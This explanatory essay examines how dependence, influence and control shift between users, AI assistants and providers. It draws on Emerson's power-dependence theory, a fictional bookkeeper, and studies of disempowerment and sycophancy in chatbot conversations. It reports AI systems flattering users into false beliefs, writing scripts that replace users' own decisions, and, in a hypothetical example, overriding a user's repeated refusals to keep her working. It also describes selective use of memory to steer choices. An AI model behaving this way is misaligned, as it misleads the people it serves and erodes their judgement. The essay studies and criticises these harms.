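# How power between users and AI systems shifts over time, and how oversight can adapt

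## What it means for power to shift between a user and an AI system

The balance of power between a user and an AI system is how much each can shape what the other does, and it can change over months of use. A user may come to rely on the system's advice, lose practice at tasks it performs, or stop checking its work, but may also get better at steering the system. Sociologists, philosophers and researchers in human–computer interaction study these changes and the role of the company that runs the system.

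Ruth, an invented user, keeps the books for three restaurants. In her first month with an AI system, she uses it to draft letters to suppliers and find errors in spreadsheets, and she rewrites about half of every draft. When it answers a tax question, she looks the answer up or calls a former colleague who knows the rules better. The system can also work as an agent, running code and sending messages itself. It asks her permission before each step, and she reads the requests.

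By the twelfth month, the letters go out as drafted. Ruth has not rung the colleague since spring. She asks the system whether to drop a difficult client and how to answer the brother she has quarrelled with. She has switched off most of the permission requests, which is fairly common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or told it to stop asking about commands. She has also written a page of standing instructions, including one not to argue with her about prices, and the system follows them. Over the same year, the company behind the system has replaced the underlying model twice without asking her.

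The word "power" covers several different changes here. Influence is the effect a system has on what a user believes, values or does. Ruth's letter to her brother is an example. Control is a party's ability to direct, correct, stop or leave the other. Ruth gave up some control when she switched off the permission requests and gained some with her page of instructions. Dependence is how much a user needs what the system supplies, given the alternatives, so Ruth's grew when she lost touch with the colleague. Drift is a gradual change in who influences or controls whom that neither party has decided on. Ruth chose to switch off the requests, but she began asking for the system's view of a difficult client before forming her own without ever deciding to.

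One of these quantities can be high while another is low. Someone may take a system's opinions very seriously and still be able to stop using it tomorrow, and an accountant may be unable to do her job without a spreadsheet program that has no effect on her opinions.

### The user, the system and the provider

Ruth deals with the system, but the company that trains or runs it (the provider) can change, monitor or withdraw it. Writers disagree about whether the power a user loses passes to the system or to the provider.

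The case that power shifts to the system itself rests on how people behave in conversations with it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people held with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week of December 2025. In the most extreme ones, users called the system "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions, or appeared to send partners and relatives messages it had written, word for word. These users were deferring to the system, and hardly to a company. Such cases are rare, and even the most common severe problem, a risk that the conversation would distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

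Interviews show how a user can hand control to an AI system. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, all from a Chinese-language online community. One said that at the start she was like the director on a film set, rewriting any reply she disliked. As they grew more attached, some interviewees came to find this sort of control distasteful, and six had deleted all their standing instructions. One of the six recalled her companion's claim that the autonomy had always been on its side, "because you cannot truly leave me".

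Lange (2026) argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that the provider holds the power. He calls this constitutive control, meaning that one outside party determines how the system responds, can change those responses without the system's consent or resistance, and can end the system's existence as something the user talks to. In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexual role-play from its companion app Replika, and people who had talked to a companion for months or years described it as cold, or as a different person. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT markedly more flattering, and withdrew it within days. Users could not prevent or undo either change from inside the conversation.

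Lange grants that users also shape their AI companions by choosing a name and persona and giving feedback, but they do so within limits that the provider sets and can change. He argues that a year of shared history doesn't alter this, because the record of the conversations lasts but the model that processes it may be new. A patient whose doctor retires starts a new relationship with another doctor, whereas a user whose provider swaps the model continues the old relationship with a different model. Like a provider, parents who hire a nanny govern a relationship from outside. They can set her duties and dismiss her, but Lange argues that the comparison is limited because they cannot change her temperament overnight.

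In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) likewise argue that the more powerful partner is typically the firm that uses the AI, partly because it has a better record of the relationship.

Lange's argument is convincing about control but leaves more room for the other view about influence, because constitutive control does not extend to each output. Nobody at the provider foresees what the system will tell Ruth about her brother. The system therefore influences her, but the provider controls the system and so can strengthen or weaken that influence for millions of people at once. Lange limits his claim to systems that cannot resist a provider's intervention.

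### Emerson's theory of power and dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) explained how power can pass from one side of a relation to the other without anyone seizing it. He objected to treating power as something a person has. He argued that calling someone powerful is meaningless until we say over whom, since the same person may dominate one acquaintance and obey another. Power is a property of the relation, and it comes from the other party's dependence.

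In Emerson's definition, B's dependence on A rises with B's motivational investment in goals that A helps B to reach, and falls with the availability of those goals outside the relation. "Goal" is meant broadly and includes rewards that a person gets without consciously seeking them. The cost of using an alternative counts too, so a colleague who charges by the hour is less of an alternative than one who doesn't. A's power over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. Emerson sets the two equal, in both directions:

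P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

A's power advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A. If both depend heavily and equally on each other, the advantage is zero, but each can still make the other do a great deal.

Power in this sense is a potential that shows only when A makes a demand that B would rather refuse. Ruth might go a year without facing such a demand. If the provider then doubled its price or withdrew the feature she uses most, her dependence would determine how much she put up with.

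The provider also depends on Ruth for her subscription, but it has many other customers, and losing her would barely affect it. Emerson's actors are persons or groups with goals, a description that fits a company easily but the system only awkwardly. Ruth's dependence on the system still makes sense, because it requires only that she have goals, but "the system's dependence on Ruth" has no clear meaning unless the system wants something from her.

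Emerson illustrates a shift in power with an example about children. A and B are each other's only playmates, and they take turns. A third child, C, then moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B, so A needs B less. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B and that B will say "yes" more often, even if none of the children understands what is going on. This is a simple case of drift, caused by a change in A's alternatives alone.

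Both quantities change in Ruth's case. Suppose, for illustration, that dependence is investment divided by alternatives. At month one, her investment is 2 on an arbitrary scale, and she has four other ways to get the same help: the colleague, a reference book, a rival system and her own practised skill. Her dependence is 2/4, or 0.5. By month twelve, her investment is 6 and she can no longer rely on the colleague or her own skill, so her dependence is 6/2, or 3.

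These numbers show only which of the two months Ruth was more dependent in. Emerson claimed to know only the direction in which each variable affects dependence, and left how they combine as an empirical question. If we subtract alternatives from investment instead of dividing, Ruth's dependence goes from −2 to 4. The order of the months is the same, but "six times as dependent" is meaningless. Even the order becomes doubtful when the two variables push dependence in opposite directions. If her investment had risen to 6 while her alternatives grew to 8, division would make her more dependent than before (0.75 against 0.5), but subtraction would show no change.

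Emerson reported two experiments in support of his argument. People conformed more to a group when they had invested more in it, and less when other groups accepted them. Both experiments studied human groups, so applying the argument to software relies on its reasoning rather than on these results.

### What a user can do about an imbalance

Emerson thought unbalanced relations unstable, because an advantage invites its own use. His equations allow exactly four changes that restore balance:

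- The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one supplies. If Ruth stops bringing her family troubles to the system and her investment falls to 3, the ratio drops from 3 to 1.5.
- The weaker party can find other sources. If she rings the colleague again and does some of the reconciliations by hand, she is back to four alternatives, and 6/4 is also 1.5.
- The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker one. Among people this usually happens through status: a group honours a valued member, who then has a reason to stay. Ruth has little to offer here, since her praise supplies nothing that a large company lacks.
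- The weaker parties can combine, so that the stronger one has nobody else to turn to. Emerson's example is organised labour.

A single user can carry out the first two alone. Some of the users Pang and colleagues interviewed limit their emotional investment in advance, while others spread it over several platforms or keep copies of their prompts and conversations. One had built her companion on her own machine, without relying on any platform, which gave her much of the control a provider would normally have. Combination requires many users to act together to put pressure on the provider. This has worked at least once, when users' protest against Luka's change to Replika contributed to the return of the old features for existing customers.

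Emerson warns against mistaking cost reduction for a restored balance. In cost reduction, the weaker party changes its values so that giving way hurts less. Ruth might decide that she never liked writing letters anyway. She would feel better, but she would be just as dependent as before and just as open to the next demand.

### Chosen reliance and drift

Dependence is not necessarily bad. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a patient who depends on a doctor. The doctor controls access to prescription drugs and much of what the patient understands about her illness, and so could harm her. Whether that happens depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interest, which medical training and ethical rules are meant to encourage. Sharma and colleagues also do not count deference or the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself. Someone who has GPS but can no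 longer navigate by the stars can still see the world as accurately and act on her values as well as before.

On this view, a person can depend heavily on a system without being harmed. That seems right about outcomes, but Emerson's point was that power exists before anyone uses it. A patient who badly needs one particular doctor is vulnerable even if the doctor is excellent. Her vulnerability is acceptable largely because she agreed to it, knows about it and could change doctors. A shift in power becomes objectionable to the extent that these conditions are missing.

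The shift may not have been anyone's choice, since a person can agree to every step without agreeing to the overall result. Ruth chose to let the system check her formulas, which is ordinary delegation. But she never decided to lose contact with the colleague. That happened through perhaps forty small decisions, each sensible at the time.

A shift in power may also be hard to notice. One reason is cost reduction, which removes the discomfort that would have served as a warning. Sharma and colleagues add that the effects compound, because someone who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion. The person may not realise this for years, as happens in some human relationships. In the conversations where they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs with the system's encouragement and acted on them, most users expressed continued belief and no regret.

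The shift may also be hard to reverse, because alternatives decay when nobody uses them. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues classed as showing heavy reliance, users often dismissed therapy, family or other help as inadequate. In Emerson's terms, this is a fall in alternatives as well as a rise in investment.

A change that happens without a decision can still be good, as many friendships and useful habits are. The lack of a decision doesn't prove harm, but it is a reason to re-examine the change, especially if the user also can't see it or it would be hard to undo.

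Control can also shift towards the user. While looking for people who treated Claude as an authority, Sharma and colleagues found some who did the reverse, requiring it to address them as "Master" and scripting its compliance. This was the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations they sorted by role, but their classifier had picked up such cases by mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how common they are overall. The researchers suggest that these exchanges might harm users by inflating their sense of authority. Ruth's instruction about prices is a milder case. She has more control over the system than in month one, and has used it to remove an objection she might have needed to hear.

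### Following the same users, or comparing new ones with old

The claim that power shifts over time is about the same person at two different times. Much of the available evidence compares different people, which can give a completely different result. Suppose a hundred early adopters would rate their dependence at 6 on their first day and every day after, while a hundred newcomers rate theirs at 4. A survey of both groups would find long-standing users two points more dependent, though nobody has changed. A similar effect occurs when people whom a system suits badly stop using it, because a later survey of long-standing users leaves them out.

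Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that longtime Claude users attempted higher-value tasks than newer users and were more likely to get a successful response. Anthropic attributes this to habits and strategies learned through use. If so, experience gives users more control. But as The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* notes, Anthropic acknowledges that differences between early and later adopters probably account for part of the gap.

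A trend across a population can reflect a change in who is being measured. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations on which users submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions grew, especially after May 2025. The researchers caution that the mix of people who send feedback may have changed, and they don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

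Studies that follow the same people over time measure changes in dependence more directly. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year, and their average rating of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87. This increase was modest, at 0.39 of the standard deviation of individual changes, so many participants' ratings may have stayed level or fallen. Later in the study, participants reported less motivation to use AI, and both their positive and their negative attitudes toward it declined. This seems at odds with Emerson's view that dependence should fall when investment falls. Participants' alternatives to AI may have shrunk faster than their motivation, or the questionnaire's measure of motivation may not capture rewards that people don't consciously seek.

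In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful over successive sessions, felt closer to it, and volunteered more about themselves. The study does not establish whether the closeness led to the disclosure. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 chatbot users twice and found that those who used a chatbot for companionship in the first survey tended to do so in the second. This is evidence that the habit lasts, but not that it grows.

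A group's average can change even when most of its members do not. *Authorship Drift* (2026) tracked 302 people through a single session of writing with a language model. Trust in the model rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn on a seven-point scale, yet it stayed stable for 76.5 percent of participants. It rose steadily in 15.6 percent and fell in 1 percent. One session is not enough evidence that this pattern would hold over a year of use, but if it did, most users would hardly resemble Ruth and a minority would resemble her closely.

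## How agreement and deference increase a system's influence

An AI system gains influence over a user when the user treats its agreement as evidence. Suppose Ruth suspects that one of her restaurant clients is hiding invoices. She describes two odd entries to the system and asks whether she is imagining things. It replies that her suspicion is well founded. The next day she returns with a late payment and a curt email, which now look like part of the same scheme, and the system agrees again. By the end of the week she is nearly sure, although the system has given her no new facts.

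Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and it can mislead even a careful person. Suppose Ruth initially puts the chance of hidden invoices at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. She assumes that the system would endorse a true suspicion 90 percent of the time and a false one 30 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, each agreement then multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3. Three agreements, if she treats them as independent, bring the odds to 27 to 9, a probability of 75 percent. Her arithmetic is correct, but if she is wrong about the system and it endorses true and false suspicions equally often, the multiplier is 1 and her estimate should have stayed at 10 percent.

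Ruth's approval can also affect other users. If she enjoyed the conversation, she may press the thumbs-up button, and providers can use such ratings in training. A common method is to train a preference model to predict which responses people will like, then train the assistant to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. If people reward agreement, the next version may agree more with everyone.

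### Measuring the risk in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues provide the most evidence on how users seek agreement and what they do when they get it. The researchers count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Because transcripts rarely show what someone values, the study mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is the risk that a conversation has these effects rather than whether it did.

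They illustrate the three kinds of distortion with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

- **Reality distortion.** The system leads her to believe that the site is degraded scrubland, when in fact endangered species live there.
- **Value judgement distortion.** She knows that the forest matters ecologically, but in talking to the system she comes to rank economic need above it, against her own values.
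- **Action distortion.** She wants to protect the forest but is short of time, so she has the system write her public comment, and the comment misstates her position.

Sharma and colleagues graded the potential for each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the potential is mild when the system lets a wrong statistic pass and severe when it confirms a delusion. For actions, it is mild when a user asks "should I send this now?" and severe when a user hands over many decisions in several areas of life.

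They used the same scale to grade four amplifying factors, which do not disempower anyone by themselves but may make disempowerment more likely. The factors are treating the system as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it for daily functioning, and vulnerability, such as a crisis or isolation. Disempowerment potential mostly rose with the severity of each factor. However, the same language model graded both the factors and disempowerment potential from the same transcript, so a conversation that seemed troubled overall could have received higher grades on both.

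A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened the 1.5 million conversations and discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7 percent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded these on all seven scales and, where the potential for harm was moderate or severe, looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as an expression of regret. It also briefly described the behaviour in each conversation. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

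To check the grading, one person graded 50 conversations on the seven scales. Opus 4.5 matched the person exactly on 74 percent of the 350 grades and came within one level on 96 percent. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because on a four-level scale a grader who always answered "mild" would be more than one level out only on the severe cases. Because only one person graded, the check also can't show whether two people would agree about what counts as severe. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the small screening model screened out 11.7 percent of those the full grading marked as moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their rates as precise.

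### What users ask for and what follows

The table combines the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the research with the patterns Sharma and colleagues found among moderate and severe cases.

| Potential distortion of | Severe cases | What the system most often supplied | Usual course within a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076 percent, or 1 in 1,300 | Sycophantic confirmation | Escalating |
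| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Verdicts on someone's character | Stable |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Complete scripts to send or follow | Stable, though many escalated |

Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment in 1 in 1,200, severe reliance in 1 in 2,500, and severe deference to the system as an authority in 1 in 3,900. Mild cases of each kind were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

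These rates vary widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did roughly 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use, the rate was below 1 percent. Ruth's spreadsheet questions therefore carry much less risk than her questions about her brother. Although severe potential for distorting beliefs is rare, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

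Conversations that distorted beliefs usually followed the pattern of Ruth and the invoices. Users brought an interpretation, asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. The system tended to endorse what the user already thought, or to answer confidently when the available information couldn't settle the question, such as what an absent person was feeling. It rarely invented facts. In one group of conversations, people who began with a suspicion came to see technical glitches and coincidences as proof of organised surveillance. In another, people who were at first unsure of a mathematical idea ended up claiming to have solved famous open problems. Some users who believed they had a special cosmic role treated each confirmation as independent evidence, the same mistake as in Ruth's arithmetic.

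Delegated value judgements usually followed a steadier pattern. Users asked "am I wrong?" or "is this manipulation?" about a partner, parent or colleague, and the system gave a verdict. They asked again as the conflict continued, and seldom pushed back. Delegated actions followed a similar pattern. Some users asked for a script before nearly every message to a romantic interest, and the system supplied the wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending. These users seldom pushed back either, but did so more often than with value judgements, perhaps because people can more easily tell that a message doesn't sound like them than that a moral verdict doesn't reflect their values.

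One likely reason the courses differ is that a user can keep fitting new events into a false belief and seeking confirmation each time, while a request for a script is finished once the script arrives. The evidence on these courses is coarse, though, because Opus 4.5 judged them from the group summaries, and each judgement then counted for every conversation in the group. "Stable" also describes only the course of one conversation, so a user who asks for one script a week in January and five a week in June could have a stable conversation every time.

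Signs that distortion had actually happened were even rarer. They appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 percent for actions. The search found none for value judgements. These figures are probably too low, since a user who regrets sending a message has no particular reason to return and tell the system.

Anthropic thinks users were voluntarily giving up their judgement and Claude went along with it when it should have redirected them. It concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not enough. This conclusion fits the conversations about actions especially well, because a script can be honest and competent and still replace a decision the user would have made differently.

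### Whether approval rewards agreement

Sharma and colleagues examined 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

The result changed when there were signs of actual harm. Approval fell well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that was not their own, but it stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it. This suggests that a provider can use ratings to detect a badly scripted message, because the user finds out when it goes wrong, but not a false belief that the user still holds.

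Part of the drop follows from the method, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret, among other signs, and people who express regret are likely to press thumbs down. The result for value judgements is also less well supported than the one for actions, since the researchers had no confirmed examples to check that classifier against. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker reply.

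A provider could still train on ratings without increasing the problem if its preference model did not favor the disempowering replies that users rate highly. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, chosen as the most effective of 3,600. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and Opus 4.5 judged which of them supported disempowerment. The researchers then used best-of-N, a procedure that takes N of the responses and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N simulates stronger training pressure.

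Suppose that half of the possible responses to a prompt are disempowering, and that a preference model selects one of N sampled responses. If the model always avoided disempowering responses where possible, it would select one only when all N were disempowering, which for N = 4 happens 6 percent of the time (0.5 to the fourth power). If it always preferred them, it would select one 94 percent of the time for the same N. If it were indifferent, it would select one 50 percent of the time for any N.

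Selecting responses with Anthropic's standard preference model, which is trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, made little difference to the share that were disempowering. This is better than the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would suggest, but using this model to train a system would do little to remove the behaviour. The test covers only one step in the feedback loop and uses deliberately difficult prompts, so it does not show that user ratings have made any released version of Claude more agreeable.

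### What a rising trend can and cannot show

Sharma and colleagues did not link conversations from the same person, so the rise in disempowerment potential among the rated conversations doesn't show that the system gained influence over particular users.

The rate of moderate or severe potential can rise even when the conversations that have it stay the same. For example, 100 rated conversations might include 90 complaints about faulty code and 10 conversations about personal matters. If two of the personal ones have moderate or severe potential, the rate is 2 percent. If the model writes better code a year later and the complaints fall to 40, the same two conversations would make up 4 percent of the total.

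A change in conversation topics probably explains part of the trend, since the share of rated conversations about software fell, but not all of it, because the rates also rose within the highest-risk topics. Within a topic, the people giving ratings may have changed, or the same kinds of people may have become more willing to confide. Signs of user vulnerability increased more than any other amplifying factor, which fits either explanation. The increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but built up over several months, so a change of model is unlikely to be the only cause.

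The researchers also asked whether topics became more popular in the months when conversations about them were more disempowering, as might happen if users were drawn to such conversations. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health but −0.92 for software development. Even a positive correlation doesn't show that users prefer disempowering conversations. If models became more disempowering on every topic and users disliked this, but disliked it least in conversations about mental health, that topic's share would still grow.

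Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which provides the system they studied, and Anthropic's models did the grading. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, so another provider could repeat the analysis on its own product, but the original conversations are private and outsiders cannot check them. Several of the findings are unflattering to Anthropic, which makes a deliberately favourable account less likely, but the graded model and the grading model could still share blind spots. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. If so, the rise in the rated sample must come largely from changes in users, or from behaviour that Anthropic's measures of sycophancy don't capture.

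### Three weeks with an agreeable system

Experiments can separate the effect of agreement from the effect of the kind of person who seeks it. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with a total of 3,075 participants. All used the same model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but varied its instructions. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views. For the neutral version, a second pass removed any validating language, because the model tended to flatter users even when not told to.

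The longest study randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of a chatbot, or to a control group with no chatbot. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics that involved doing something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do some harm.

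Most participants still preferred to get advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19, or about a fifth of the typical spread between participants). The sycophantic group also reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice.

They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20), though they spent no less time with other people. In Emerson's terms, the alternatives were still available but had become a little less attractive. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the main outcomes.

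The shift in where people would turn for advice appeared early and then persisted. Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them grew across the sessions, and grew faster in the sycophantic group. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so this growth must have come from the participants and not from the chatbot storing information about them.

Participants in the sycophantic group were no more certain of their views than those in the neutral group. The groups also did not differ detectably in intellectual humility (d = 0.01), in how participants rated themselves against the average person (d = 0.06), or in how well they felt other people understood them (d = −0.08). This is evidence against Ruth's invoices being typical. For most people over three weeks, agreement seems to have made the system a more appealing adviser without making them surer that they were right. The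 spirals in Sharma and colleagues' data may affect a small minority, which a study of this size would be unlikely to detect in its averages.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59 percent of the shift towards the chatbot as an adviser, and the perceived helpfulness of the conversations accounted for 48 percent. These shares overlap, so they can't be added, and the study didn't vary either factor independently of the other. Still, the results agree with the shorter studies. In one, 391 people rated a sycophantic chatbot higher than a neutral one on emotional support (d = 0.54) and on validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73), but not detectably higher on information (d = 0.07). In another, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. Those who used the sycophantic one felt more strongly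 that they had already discussed the matter enough (d = 0.26) and expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (d = 0.18). People who feel this way may skip a conversation that could have corrected them.

The experiment may overstate the effect of ordinary use, because the researchers made the chatbot sycophantic on purpose and chose topics where sycophancy would matter. But it may also understate the effect, since many commercial assistants remember their users and people use them for far longer than three weeks.

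### Whether a longer history makes a system more agreeable

Agreement might also increase because the system has more information about the user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave the material from these chats to five models and asked each model for advice on ten personal conflicts.

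The ten conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in each case forum members had decided that the poster had. A response counted as sycophantic only if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified the responses, and its labels matched the majority label from three human judges on 81.5 percent of a sample.

Without any history, the models gave sycophantic answers between 30 and 73 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues compared this with how the models answered when given either the full conversations or a memory profile, a short summary of the user like those commercial assistants keep. The profile raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 45 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started at 30 percent, by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4, and by 16 points for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations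 had much smaller effects on these models, of 12, 2 and 4 points respectively.

This pattern suggests that the amount of history is not the main factor. The profile contained less information than the conversations, but it came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the researchers suspect that this instruction caused much of the effect. If so, a provider could reduce the effect by rewording the instruction, without deleting any stored memories.

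By contrast, the sycophantic share for Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose by 25 points with the full conversations but did not change significantly with the profile. It also rose by 15 points with artificial conversations that contained nothing about the user, so length alone may have affected it. Some long inputs made this model produce gibberish, and the researchers had to exclude 38 percent of the real conversation histories from its tests. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, did not change significantly with either the conversations or the profile, so information about a user does not always make a model agree with them more.

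A model can also agree with users in how it presents an issue, by describing a policy in terms that suit a conservative or a liberal reader without endorsing either side. Jain and colleagues had two of the models explain political topics to the students, who rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. History alone made no significant difference, but where the model could infer a student's politics correctly, the match rose by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

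These results all compare answers given with a history to answers given without one, so they don't show how agreement changes between the first week and the fiftieth. A system's agreeableness could stop increasing after a few days.

### The alignment drift hypothesis

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) proposes a way the change could continue throughout a conversation. When the model writes a reply, it also processes its earlier replies and its earlier guesses about what the user really meant. As these guesses accumulate, they come to shape the replies more than the user's latest message does. Yao calls this alignment drift.

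In Yao's example, an exhausted employee asks a system for help with a report due the next morning, then says she doesn't want to write it. The system has inferred from earlier conversations that she badly needs the job. It expresses sympathy and returns to the report. When she refuses again, it offers an easier way to do the work. Finally, it points out that she is still talking to it, as though this proved she wanted to finish. She gives in, completes the report and thanks the system, which strengthens the pattern.

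Yao divides the process into three phases. At first, the user corrects the system often and tells it little. Later, she corrects it less and confides more because its guesses are usually good. In the third, critical phase, her corrections stop working because the system treats an objection as another problem to solve in the usual way. Yao claims that earlier corrections can slow the drift, but only ending or clearing the conversation can stop it, because the uncorrected replies stay in the text.

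Yao's starting point is sound, since a language model's replies do depend on the earlier text. The rest is a hypothesis based on observation of long-term use, and Yao states that no controlled experiment has tested it. It assumes that the system selects whatever reply will keep the user talking, which may be true of some products but not others. The claim that drift never reverses within a conversation is especially strong, and GPT-5.1's results in Jain and colleagues' experiment give some reason to doubt that accumulated history always pulls a model away from what it would otherwise say.

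Researchers could test the hypothesis by cutting long conversations off after 10, 50 and 200 exchanges, adding the same refusal at each point, and counting how often the system accepts it. If Yao is right, acceptance should fall as the history grows and recover when the history is cleared. The test would also distinguish drift from sycophancy. In the report's example, the system overrides what the user says she wants, whereas a merely agreeable system would have told her to go to bed.

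Yao also relies on a formal model by Chandra and colleagues, in which even an ideal Bayesian reasoner who knows that a chatbot is sycophantic can spiral into a false belief when talking to it. This result is stronger than the invoice example, where knowing how often the system agreed with false suspicions would have protected Ruth. But the model concerns an idealised user and doesn't show how often real people spiral.

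### When deferring is reasonable

Many users want to defer to AI systems, and they may be right to. Sharma and colleagues note that children defer to parents and that some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority. They also say that users may rate conversations with disempowerment potential more highly because of a lasting human wish to defer, not just a short-term weakness. They think that when a user is in acute danger, her immediate safety should come before concern for her independence.

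The case for deferring is strongest on questions of fact. Suppose Ruth would answer 70 of 100 tax questions correctly and the system would answer 90. By deferring, she makes 20 fewer mistakes and saves time. But if she states her own answer first and the system always agrees, it is right on the same 70 questions, and she becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. Deferring to an adviser helps only if the adviser will sometimes contradict you, so sycophancy removes the main reason for deferring.

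Questions of value are harder because there is no agreed set of answers to check against. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that a system that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them even when it is meant to help. Not everyone shares this ethical view. Someone who takes moral guidance from a priest or a wiser friend may be living by her own values, which include trusting that person.

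The view also affects the measurements. The preference-model test counted a direct answer to a user who had asked for a moral judgement as disempowering, but not a refusal or a reply that turned the question back to her. The researchers found cases where the grader classified the same advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". They were therefore partly measuring the system's manner of answering, and a user who wants a straight answer could reasonably prefer the response they counted as disempowering.

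But people can want agreement from an adviser without trusting its judgement. In the last of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people tried the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood is a legitimate reason to enjoy a conversation, but it doesn't justify letting the system decide whether to leave a job.

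A wish to defer can also be short-lived. In Sharma and colleagues' data, some people asked Claude to draft messages to partners and relatives, and then sent them. Some of them returned soon afterwards to say that they regretted it instantly, or that "it wasn't me".

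## How memory, attachment and the cost of leaving increase dependence

If Ruth decided after a year that her AI system agreed with her too readily, she could move to a rival, but moving would be harder than at the start. The provider holds a record of what she has told the system, and the rival would know nothing about her at first. She might also miss the old system. In Emerson's terms, these difficulties make her more dependent even when good rivals exist.

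### Memory power asymmetry

Two people who have known each other for years forget most of what they said to each other. Dorri and Zwick argue that this makes it easier to forgive old quarrels and to change without having to explain the change, and that it prevents either person from using the whole of their past against the other. When one partner is a company running an AI system, only the human forgets. Dorri and Zwick call the resulting imbalance memory power asymmetry, in which one party is far better able to record, keep, retrieve and combine their shared history, and can choose which parts of it to bring up.

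The provider has a record of Ruth's conversations, most of which she can't recall. This differs from the familiar problem of companies knowing things their customers don't, because Ruth was present at every conversation and the record contains no secrets from her. It also differs from a breach of privacy, because the provider has the advantage even if it never shows the record to anyone. Dorri and Zwick think the asymmetry can affect people before anyone exploits it. Ruth might stop mentioning her brother simply because she knows the provider will keep what she says.

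They describe four dimensions of the advantage. Persistence is how long a memory lasts, and accuracy is how well it matches what happened. Accessibility is how easily someone can find an item and bring it up at a useful moment. Integration is how much the memory links items from different times and subjects. Ruth's old diaries are persistent and fairly accurate, but finding anything in them would take her an evening, and they don't connect her quarrels with her brother to the tax season.

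Dorri and Zwick propose four routes from memory to power:

- **Strategic deployment.** The system brings up selected episodes to influence a present decision. It might remind Ruth that she regretted dropping a client last March and leave out the client she was glad to lose.
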